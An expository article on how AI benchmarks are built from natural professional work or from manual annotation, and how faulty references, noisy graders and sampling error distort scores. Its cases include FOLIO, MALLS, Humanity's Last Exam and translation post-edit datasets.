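# Naturalistic benchmarks from professional work compared with manually annotated evaluation sets

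## Two ways to build a test set, and how noise distorts a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and buyers, regulators and forecasters treat the scores as evidence of what the models can do. A naturalistic benchmark is built from work that professionals did for reasons other than testing, such as a translation that an agency corrected or a bug that a programmer fixed. For an annotated benchmark, people write the tasks, plant the mistakes or label the answers specifically for the test. The choice between the two affects what a score means and how much of it is error, and therefore how fast models appear to improve.

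Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, give an example from proofreading. A scientific paper contained the sentence "The algorithm descripted in the previous sections has several advantages", and a copy editor changed "descripted" to "described". The sentence comes from a collection of 9,919 journal articles, mostly in physics and mathematics, that Daudaravicius, Banchs and colleagues (2016) assembled in *A Report on the Automatic Evaluation of Scientific Writing Shared Task*. Professional editors had corrected the articles for the publisher, and neither the writer of this sentence nor its editor was thinking of a test.

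An annotator could build a similar item by planting an error in the corrected sentence. She changes "has" to "have" and records "has" as the right answer. Both methods give the test-maker a flawed sentence and a fix for scoring a proofreading model.

An annotator who puts an error into a sentence knows what is wrong with it, but an editor's change doesn't always correct an error. Elsewhere in the collection, an author had written "we must note that we still have no means of deciding", and the editor cut "must note that we". The original was wordy but grammatical, yet a model that leaves it alone is scored as having missed an error. Daudaravicius and colleagues concede that some of the edits are "matters of opinion" that nobody could fairly be expected to spot. However, "descripted" is a mistake that people writing in a second language really make, and an annotator inventing errors may never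 think of it.

### Four parts, each natural or made

Any benchmark of this sort has up to four parts:

- the task, meaning the material and what the model has to do with it;
- the error, if the material contains one;
- the reference, which is the answer or fix that the benchmark treats as correct;
- the grader, which is whatever decides whether an answer passes (a test suite, a metric, a model or a human reviewer).

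Each part of a test set can be natural or made, and most test sets mix the two. In the copy-editing collection, the text, the errors and the fixes are natural, but the organisers of Daudaravicius and colleagues' contest devised the task and the grading. Systems had to decide whether a given sentence needed editing, and were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that the editor had changed with the share of changed sentences that the system flagged. This metric was forgiving even though the text was natural. About 36% of the sentences had changes, so a program that flags every sentence gets an F1 of 0.53, while the best entry in the contest got 0.63.

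Some test sets pair natural errors with references made for the dataset. *Diamonds in the Rough* (2019), a paper on turning rough drafts into fluent sentences, describes an earlier contest called Helping Our Own, whose makers looked for errors in published papers and then edited them. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests business data analysis on wholly invented records, because representative company data are rarely public. Its designers first write down facts about a fictional firm, such as that a cotton tank top develops holes after washing between months 4 and 9, and then generate customer reviews and ratings from those facts. The model has to work back from the reviews and ratings to the facts. The designers know the answer with more certainty than a real company's records could give them, though a real company's reviews may look quite different.

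The table shows where some of the later benchmarks fit. SWE-bench is a coding test built from repairs to public software projects, and GDPval tests models on producing the kinds of work that office and professional jobs require.

| Case | Task | Error | Reference | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | made: experts write questions | none | made | made: a model compares answers |
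| Translation post-edits | natural | natural: the machine's own mistakes | natural: the translator's correction | made: a metric or reviewer |
| Copy-edited papers | natural text, made question | natural | natural | made: a metric |
| Planted errors in papers or code | natural material | made | natural: the original version | usually made |
| SWE-bench | natural: a reported problem | natural | natural: the merged fix | natural tests, put to a new use |
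| GDPval | mixed: professionals write up tasks based on their work | none | mixed: a professional's product | made: expert reviewers |

### Where natural data should help and where it may hurt

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a benchmark's score is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. One way to check it is to see whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Rankings from BBQ-accuracy, which developers often report as their only measure of social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as answer format, produced more similar rankings than benchmarks that shared a subject.

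Natural data should help when the claim is about professional work. For testing whether a model can repair real bugs, a sample of real bugs is close to the task being measured. Natural data may be a handicap for testing a narrower ability. Repairing a real bug takes reading, planning and tool use, so a failure does not reveal which of these was missing. Someone studying logical deduction is probably better off with problems written to isolate it.

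The clearest advantage of natural data is its *ecological validity*, which is how far the tasks and conditions resemble those in which people will use the system. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) compares two sets of questions about pictures. For the VQA dataset, sighted crowd workers wrote questions meant to stump "a smart robot", although helping blind people was part of the stated motivation. For VizWiz, blind people provided both the photographs and the questions. These questions nearly always began with "what", 21% of them required reading text in the picture, and many of the photographs were too poor for any answer. Models that did well on VQA at the time did poorly on VizWiz.

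*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes realism from coverage, since examples can look exactly like real use and still leave out parts of the field. For example, *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace a data error to its cause, compares planted faults with ten incidents from real data pipelines. Almost all the real incidents involved faulty logic that ran without any visible symptom, while the planted faults covered a wider range. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets. But the strongest found the cause of 43% of planted faults and 70% of real ones, while the weakest stayed at about 10% on each, so the gap between them grew from 32 points to 60. Ten incidents are far too few to settle the gap's true size, but they suggest that two test sets can rank models in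 the same order and still give very different gaps between them.

*Reliability* is whether a repeated measurement gives the same result. Makers of annotated sets usually report how often their annotators agree. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn against treating agreement as proof that the labels are right, since an unclear instruction can lead annotators to the same wrong answer. They trace bad labels to five sources: plain error, ambiguity, impossibility (no right label is available), subjectivity, and the identity of the annotator. Several of these also affect natural references, where they are usually harder to notice. The copy-editing collection has only one edited version of each paragraph, so it can't show how often a second editor would have made the same changes. The advantage of a natural reference is that somebody depended on it, as when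 a journal printed the sentence or a project shipped the fix.

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes the test's tasks or answers. Natural data is more prone to it because published work is on the web, often with the fix beside the error. Newly made items start out unseen, and their makers can keep some of them private. Private or very recent professional work also avoids the problem for a while.

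*Saturation* occurs when the top scores are too close to the ceiling to separate models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports a study of sixty widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, and notes that saturation can occur well below 100%. Difficult natural tasks should delay saturation. But if many of the references are faulty, the ceiling is lower, and readers may mistake the missing points for difficulty.

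### How common natural tasks were by 2024

The broadest count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. A language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then read them and kept 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what its makers said it measured, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

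Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 32.3% used partly real tasks, such as shopping requests from real people carried out on a mock website. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. These categories overlap because one benchmark can contain several kinds of task. In 43.3% of the benchmarks, the authors wrote at least some items by hand, and in 31.2% a language model generated at least some. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

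Even "fewer than 10%" is probably too high by the four-part standard above. Bean and colleagues' example of a complete real-world task is writing a database query from a question in plain English, and they cite Dr.Spider, a benchmark derived from the older Spider. This type of task is real, but Spider's questions were made for the benchmark. De Vries and colleagues had already reported that eleven computer science students wrote them, with instructions to cover certain query patterns, and that none of the students wanted to know anything from the databases.

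The review itself relies on manual annotation, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 articles coded by two people (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences, and it stops in 2024. These limits exclude several of the naturalistic benchmarks in the later sections, so the review is a better guide to academic habits than to what developers use now.

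### What a noisy grader does to a score

Graders make two kinds of mistake. A *false rejection* is a correct answer that the grader fails, and a *false acceptance* is a wrong or inadequate answer that it passes. Suppose a model truly succeeds on a share q of the tasks, the grader rejects a share r of correct answers, and it accepts a share a of wrong ones. Passes then come from two places: the correct answers that survive grading, q(1 − r), and the wrong answers that slip through, (1 − q)a. Adding them up and rearranging gives

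observed score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − r − a)q.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the matching correction to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 worked out how to estimate the prevalence of a condition from an imperfect screening test. The formula doesn't depend on the grader being a model, so it also holds for a test suite or a hurried reviewer.

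If r = 0.2 and a = 0.1, a model that truly solves 50% of the tasks scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%, and one that solves 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66%. A perfect system scores 80%, which is the *noise ceiling* of this benchmark, and a system that gets everything wrong scores 10%. The observed score is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above.

When a model's true accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its observed score rises by only 21 points instead of 30. A right answer passes with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability a, so turning a wrong answer into a right one raises its chance of passing by 1 − r − a. This difference is the slope of the observed score against true accuracy, and here it is 0.7, so the observed gain is 70% of the true gain. If r + a = 1, the slope is zero and the score doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

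The distortion is worse near the top of the scale than the slope suggests, because people tend to think about high scores in terms of failures. When a model's true accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, its true failure rate halves. Its score on this benchmark rises only from 77.2% to 78.6%, and its apparent failure rate falls by about a sixteenth. Anyone who does not know that the ceiling is 80% will conclude that progress has stalled with a fifth of the tasks still unsolved.

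If r and a are known, rearranging the formula gives q = (observed score − a) / (1 − r − a). But somebody has to estimate both rates by checking graded answers by hand, and dividing by 1 − r − a magnifies any error in the estimates. If people checked 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the example, the corrected score of 80% would still be uncertain by about 9 points either way, according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even with an unlimited number of test tasks.

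Graders' error rates also depend on which answers they check. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) measured both rates for twelve language models that reviewed hardware designs written in code. The models rejected about 22% of the correct designs. They accepted 28 of 504 buggy designs when language models had made the bugs while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 when a program had planted a single change, such as a swapped operator, in the same designs. Calibrating these reviewers on planted errors would put *a*, the rate at which they accept wrong answers, at about 2%, when the more realistic figure is nearer 6%. Neither kind of bug comes from a human engineer, so the true rate in professional use could differ from both.

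So far r and a have been the same for every model. In that case, grading errors shrink the differences between models but preserve their order, as long as r + a is below 1. If the rates differ between models, the order can change. Suppose two models both succeed on 70% of tasks, with a = 0.1 for each, but the grader rejects 20% of the first model's correct answers and 10% of the second's. They score 59% and 66%, and the seven-point gap comes entirely from the grader's errors.

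*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where this reverses a result. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the model Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two grading models put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The first grader's slope was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so its verdicts on Gemma were close to guesswork. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Calibrating on each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead about threefold. Fiedler chose biology as the bad case, to contrast with mathematics, where the graders were steadier. Even in mathematics, two practically tied models came out about four points apart.

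Unequal rates could easily arise with natural references too. If a test suite accepts only answers that resemble the fix a project merged, a model that saw this fix in training is more likely to match it. Contamination would then help the model both by raising its success rate on these tasks and by making the tests less likely to reject its correct answers.

### Sampling error is a separate problem

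Even with a perfect grader, a score would be somewhat uncertain, because a benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger population. If each answer either passes or fails, a score p on n independent tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. A score of 80% on 500 tasks therefore has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points. Four times as many tasks would halve both the standard error and the width of the interval.

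The uncertainty is larger for the difference between two models. If each scores around 80% on a separate set of 500 tasks, the gap between them is uncertain by about 5 points. Running both on the same tasks reduces this uncertainty because they tend to fail on the same ones. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the uncertainty drops back to 3.5 points. Leaderboards often rank models on smaller gaps than that. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

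Natural data is particularly prone to clustering, with many bugs from one project or many paragraphs by one author. Tasks from the same source are not independent, so the simple formula understates the standard error. Miller shows that accounting for clusters triples the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

Adding tasks reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the error from faulty references or a faulty grader if the new tasks have the same faults. In the worked example, a model with a true rate of 80% scores about 66% on 500 tasks, with an interval of roughly 62% to 70%. The interval is calculated correctly but doesn't contain the true rate. With 50,000 tasks, it would narrow to less than half a point either side of 66%, and readers couldn't detect the problem from an error bar on a leaderboard.

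Faults of this kind show up only when someone rechecks the items. An early version of the *RTLReviewBench* results seemed to show a blind spot, with most of the twelve models missing 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. An audit of the benchmark's labels traced all of those misses to three faulty items. On the remaining items, nine of the twelve models missed no bugs.

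## Errors in annotated sets: FOLIO, MALLS and Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmark makers normally check annotated labels before release. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. They divide the work into four stages. First, the team chooses the material, decides how much text counts as one item and writes guidelines that define each label. Second, it recruits and trains annotators, often giving the same item to several of them. Third, it assesses quality, mostly by measuring how often annotators agree and sometimes by comparing their labels with "gold" labels from experts. If quality is poor, the team can rewrite the guidelines, retrain annotators or discard items. Otherwise it moves to the fourth stage, adjudication, where it uses a majority vote or discussion to combine an item's labels into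 one reference answer.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others, so many teams report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two annotators who each mark 90% of sentences as correct would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them even if they marked at random. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

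Manual annotation gives a test's makers control that they wouldn't have over found data. They can choose the mix of questions. In MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDF files that Zhang revised in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a fifth of the questions deliberately have no answer in the document, so a model that always answers loses points. The annotation guidelines define what counts as correct, while a copy editor's change comes with no such definition. Makers can also write new tasks, which at least delays contamination.

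### Why annotators can agree and still be wrong

One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as suggestions that a woman wanted sex. Because people in court constantly interrupt each other, the coders couldn't tell whether to count a broken-up exchange once or three times. The team decided to code longer stretches of text to raise agreement. This made the labels more consistent, but a suggestion made three times in one stretch now counted only once. The labels therefore lost part of what the team wanted to measure, since the interviewee thought that hearing a claim five times has more effect than hearing it once.

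Another interviewee had asked crowdworkers to rate the clarity of websites' terms of service. Removing the web formatting would make the text easier to read, but it would also remove the bold type and font sizes that affect the original page's clarity. Annotators could then agree perfectly in their ratings of a version that customers never saw.

Most of the interviewees who managed projects calculated agreement between annotators and tried to get it high, because they felt they needed it for others to accept their labels. Several said that high agreement didn't imply correctness, and one described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers should be doing. The interviewees were a small group, all based in North America, but the published record suggests that other checks are rare. For example, giving the same annotator the same item again later helps to separate carelessness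 from real differences of opinion. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported doing this.

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, looked at what the main AI conferences require of dataset submitters. Some conferences ask them to describe how they made the data, but these descriptions don't measure its quality. Somebody has to recheck the items to find out how many labels are wrong.

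### Rechecking FOLIO and MALLS

FOLIO and MALLS test whether a model can translate English into first-order logic, a formal language in which a program can check whether one statement follows from others. FOLIO contains short stories and conclusions, with a formula for each and a label for whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown given the story. MALLS contains roughly 28,000 pairs of English sentences and formulas written by GPT-4, including a test set of 1,000 pairs that its makers said humans had checked.

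Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, rechecked all 275 items in FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 in MALLS's test set. Two reviewers with training in logic each took half the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct on 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, and discussed these until they agreed. They concluded that the formula was wrong in 117 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 MALLS items (42%).

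A quarter of the faulty FOLIO formulas broke the rules of the notation, for example through a missing parenthesis or a misspelt symbol. The rest, and nearly all the faulty ones in MALLS, were valid formulas that meant something different from the English. This item comes from MALLS:

- **Sentence:** "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities."
- **Original reference:** ∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)))
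- **Corrected reference:** ∀x (Vacation(x) → ((BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)) → Relaxing(x)))

The original formula has the implication backwards. It states that every relaxing vacation includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the English sentence allows a relaxing vacation without beautiful scenery. A model that translated the sentence correctly would fail this item, because the grader passes only formulas that are logically equivalent to the reference.

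The 42.5% error rate depends partly on what counts as an item. FOLIO's validation set has 202 single-sentence conclusions and 73 stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong. Brunello and colleagues estimate that the set has about 640 sentences. If each faulty item contained only one faulty sentence, the error rate per sentence would be about 18%. This is a minimum, since some stories presumably contain several faulty sentences.

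A third dataset gives some evidence that the reviewers were not too strict. They found no errors in its 213 formulas, which students had written for exercises in a logic course and the instructors' software had validated. This dataset is the closest of the three to naturalistic data, since the students were doing coursework, but it is clean because of that validation. Software can't validate translations of ordinary English sentences in the same way, since their meaning is often open to dispute. The reviewers thought that 18% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items had more than one defensible translation.

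Brunello and colleagues then tested three models against the old and the new references:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

With corrected references, accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points. On FOLIO, Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7, so the faulty references had hidden most of the difference between the two models. On MALLS, Gemma's lead hardly changed.

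Fairer grading may not account for all of the rise. The models receive a list of the symbols they may use, and the reviewers corrected these lists too, so the models also had better instructions in the second test. On MALLS, only 58 of the 100 original references were right, yet Gemma scored 66% against them, so it must have matched some wrong ones. It may have made the same mistakes as GPT-4, or a faulty symbol list may have led it to the faulty formula. Either way, wrong references caused some false acceptances as well as false rejections.

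### Humanity's Last Exam

FOLIO's sentences are mostly simple enough for a patient reader to check, whereas the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are meant to be at the limit of what experts know. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects, using a prize pool to attract good submissions. Contributors supplied an answer and a rationale with each question, and expert reviewers then assessed the submissions.

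In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Based on the published literature, FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

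Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response and estimated the error rate at about 18% from their own check. FutureHouse's estimate was higher, perhaps partly because it counted misleading answers as well as wrong ones.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) then checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, the team ran several models on each question eight times to look for suspicious disagreements, and internal reviewers made the decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 items passed unchanged. Two groups of experts independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and after a final review the team accepted 1,143 repaired items and marked the other 689 as uncertain.

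These numbers overstate the errors that affected scoring, because some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. The models' scores give a better estimate of how many items had a changed question or answer. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the changed items. If its results on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up about 26% of the set, since a 38-point gain on 26% of the items produces a 10-point gain overall. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

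Some of the corrections are clear-cut. One question described complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The original answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, but the corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

Others are more debatable. One item concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes each word and a target model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models assign to the word. The question is what the expected acceptance rate is if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips calculate the two probabilities in slightly different ways. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate on a real machine might prefer the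 original. The more basic problem is that the question didn't specify whether it meant the rate in theory or in practice.

Wrong reference answers also distort measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gives the right answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the reference is wrong. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

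The faulty items had lowered every model's score by between 8 and 12 points, but the ranking of the seven models hardly changed when they were accounted for. Two models that had tied at 30.0% ended up 0.6 points apart, and the others kept their order.

The gains may be somewhat too large, because the models that helped to propose repairs were given earlier models' answers to the same questions. Experts made the final choice, but their corrected answers may still lean towards the answers that models tend to produce. Brunello and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the tested models' outputs from their reviewers.

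### How a difficulty filter selects wrong answers

Besides rushed review, the screening of questions probably contributed to the many faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Before a question reached the reviewers, the organisers tested it on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 submission attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this filter. A question can pass because it is hard, but also because its reference answer is wrong, which makes a model that answers correctly appear to fail.

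Let w be the share of submissions with a wrong reference and f the share of sound questions that the models fail. If the models practically never match a wrong reference, the share of wrong references among the questions that pass is

w / (w + (1 − w)f).

If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference, all 3,500 would pass and would make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed. The 5% is only an illustration, and many attempts may have been new versions of the same question. But contributors could have been quite careful and still produced a pool with this share of wrong answers. The expert reviewers would then have had to catch these errors in the few minutes they spent on each question.

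The filter does remove wrong references that come from a common misconception the models share, because the models' answers match the reference and the organisers reject the question. The wrong references that get through are those the models disagree with, so they are especially likely to penalise a model for a correct answer.

As models improve, these bad references account for a growing share of their apparent failures. Naturalistic benchmarks will also favour tasks with bad references or overly strict tests if their makers keep only the tasks that models fail.

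### What an audit of suspicious items leaves out

Zhang's revision of MMLongBench-Doc, by contrast, used model failures to find bad reference answers after release. He started with questions that one document-reading system had answered confidently but got no credit for, and checked the reference answers against the PDFs. He changed or removed 106 of the 1,082 items. In 26 cases, the question was sound but the reference answer was wrong. For example, Amazon's allowance for returned goods fell from 156 to 62 between 2016 and 2017, but the reference gave the change as 60.3% instead of -60.3%. He removed ten questions because they came with the wrong document.

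Some of the faults came from rules the annotators had never settled. One brochure has a question about how many dogs and cats are on a page, and the reference answer is zero for both. The reference answer to a similar question about sunglasses on another page is "Not answerable". A model that treats the two questions consistently will get one of them wrong, however well it reads the brochure.

The 106 corrections amount to 9.8% of the benchmark, but Zhang looked mainly where errors were likely and acknowledges that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured". The true rate could be higher than 9.8%, since he left unchanged about 95 other items where a capable system disagreed with the reference but he couldn't prove the reference wrong. His method would also tend to miss wrong references that the system matched. Correcting only the items that a system failed can raise its score but can't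 lower it, so the revised benchmark may overstate the scores of systems that make similar mistakes.

Auditing suspicious items is still an efficient way to improve a benchmark. Brunello and colleagues simulated a reviewer who starts with the formulas that Gemma flagged as wrong or doubtful. After this reviewer had read about 20% of the FOLIO items or 5% of the MALLS items, 90% of the references would be correct. In random order, the reviewer would need to read 76%. But Brunello and colleagues could calculate this reduction in reading only because two people had already checked every item.

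Estimating a benchmark's error rate requires a random sample, but the sample does not have to be large. If 10% of the references are wrong, checking 200 randomly chosen items will usually give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of the true rate.

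## Translation: professional post-edits and annotated test sets

Professional translators now routinely correct machine drafts instead of translating from scratch. An agency loads the client's document into a translation management system, which splits it into segments, usually a sentence or a short phrase each. The system looks up each segment in a translation memory, a store of earlier translations, and sends those without a close match to a machine translation engine. A translator then corrects the draft, and the agency delivers the result. The process leaves three texts for each segment: the source, the machine's output and the corrected version, or post-edit. Together they form a ready-made test item that contains any real error the machine made and the translator's correction.

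### LangMark

Velazquez, Grace and colleagues (2025) released *LangMark*, a dataset of 206,983 of these triplets from the translation company Welocalize. The source texts are English marketing documents from Smartsheet, which makes work-management software. The translations are in Brazilian Portuguese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Each language has about 28,000 to 33,000 triplets, except Russian, which has 8,648.

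Welocalize required its linguists to have more than five years of industry experience, native-level fluency in the target language and a specialism in the subject. They worked in their usual software, with glossaries and lists of terms to leave in English. Their instructions were to keep as much of the machine translation as they could while making the result read as if it had been originally written in the target language.

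The team drew triplets at random from 967 files and filtered them lightly, using software to remove personal and other sensitive information and deleting duplicates. But the linguists were told to use machine translation only for segments without a 75% match in the translation memory, so the dataset probably contains less of the client's repetitive text than the original documents did.

In the test built on this dataset, a model receives a source segment and the engine's draft, and must improve the draft or leave it alone. It also receives the 20 most similar source segments from the rest of the dataset, with their post-edits. The score is chrF, a metric from 0 to 100 that measures how many short character sequences the model's version shares with the linguist's.

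A program that leaves every draft unchanged does well on this test, scoring 89.4 in Portuguese and 81.3 in German. GPT-4o beat this baseline in six of the seven languages, by 3.7 points in Japanese and by less than a point in the other five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the baseline in every language, by as much as 4.5 points in Italian. According to Velazquez and colleagues, it caught more of the segments that needed changes than models that edited less, but it also rewrote many that the linguists had left alone. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Claude's lower scores also don't show that its translations were worse than the drafts, because chrF penalises good alternative wordings as well as mistakes.

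### Counting edits

The simplest measure of how much a translator changed is the edit rate:

edit rate = number of edits / number of words in the corrected text.

An edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one word. Some versions also count moving a phrase as a single edit. The appendix to *LangMark* has an example in which GPT-4o did the editing:

- **Source:** "Create reports and dashboards in a workspace or start from scratch."
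- **Draft:** "Crea report e pannelli di controllo in un workspace o inizia da zero."
- **Edited:** "Crea report e dashboard in un workspace o inizia da zero."

"Pannelli di controllo" is a normal Italian translation of "dashboards". Changing it to "dashboard" makes sense if the client uses the English word for this feature, but a client with a different glossary might want the opposite change. The edit takes one replacement and two deletions. The edited sentence has 11 words, so the edit rate is 3/11, or 27%. The linguists' Italian post-edits average about 15%, so this looks like a worse draft than usual.

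Other edits fix clear errors. One Japanese draft replaced a placeholder for a filter's name with a percent sign, so users would have seen a garbled message. The linguists themselves corrected a German draft that translated "pitch", in the business sense, as tar. Some edits are matters of taste. A Portuguese draft told users that they might see a new tab instead of a new window, and GPT-4o added "abrindo" ("opening") to make it sound more natural. The draft was clear without this change, which is one edit in 20 words, or 5%.

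The edit rate does not reflect these differences. Replacing the German word for tar could count as a single edit, while switching to the client's preferred word for dashboards counts as three.

When a term is repeated, a benchmark can count one translation choice as many errors. In *APEX-VW*, Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) had professionals post-edit Spanish translations of seven British health service documents about virtual wards, which provide hospital care at home. The documents are real, but the team commissioned the translations for research. In one document, the engine usually translated "virtual ward" as "sala virtual", but the linguists preferred "unidad de hospitalización virtual". This change takes three edits each time, and the term occurs 35 times in the English, so this one choice could account for roughly a hundred edits. The term appears in 31 of the document's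 320 segments, and a benchmark that scores segments separately could count the choice as an error in nearly a tenth of them.

Most datasets of post-edits, including LangMark, split documents into separate segments. APEX-VW keeps the segments in order, so it can be used to test whether a system learns from the first correction and applies it to the rest.

### How much editors vary

A LangMark triplet has only one post-edit. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) collected several post-edits of each draft from 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were real social media posts and biomedical abstracts, but the study commissioned the editing.

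First, three translators per language edited every draft. The team treated words that all three changed as major errors and words that two changed as minor ones. This reasonably separates necessary changes from preferences, although three editors can share a preference. Another 24 translators then took part in the main experiment, some with suspected errors highlighted and some without. The remaining 12 assessed quality.

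The three Dutch translators who worked without highlights changed very different amounts of the same text. On the biomedical abstracts, they changed 2%, 10% and 19% of the characters, and on the social media posts 7%, 18% and 32%. The fastest translator changed the least on both. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between translators' speed and how much they improved the drafts, so this translator may have left wording alone because it was good enough.

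However, an untouched segment can contain a mistake that the editor missed. To test for this, the team planted 13 critical errors in the drafts. For one, they deleted the negation from "No significant differences were found", which reversed a medical result. Three of the six translators who worked without highlights failed to correct it. Overall, these six fixed 44% of the planted errors. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), a later study of eight professionals, put the figure at 62.5% without highlights and about 90% with them.

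If a mistake like this survives post-editing, the reference translation is wrong. Agencies probably miss fewer errors than these studies suggest, because both studies used bare editing interfaces, while translators ordinarily have a spellchecker and sometimes a second reader. But neither study supports treating an unedited draft as a verified translation.

Differences between editors can also look like differences between engines. In APEX-VW, one linguist edited the output of DeepL and ModernMT, with edit rates of 6% to 10%. Another edited the output of Language Weaver and an OpenAI model, with rates of 34% to 55%. The gap could reflect the engines, the documents or the linguists, because no two engines translated the same document and no two linguists edited the same engine's output. The Dutch translators in QE4PE differed by a larger factor than these two linguists, even though they edited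 identical drafts. Escribe and colleagues rightly warn against using their APEX-VW figures to rank the engines.

### Why a post-edit favours the engine that wrote the draft

A sentence usually has many good translations. Post-editors keep whatever they can of the machine's draft, so their version will contain many of that engine's arbitrary choices. Another engine that made different but equally good choices will score lower against that version.

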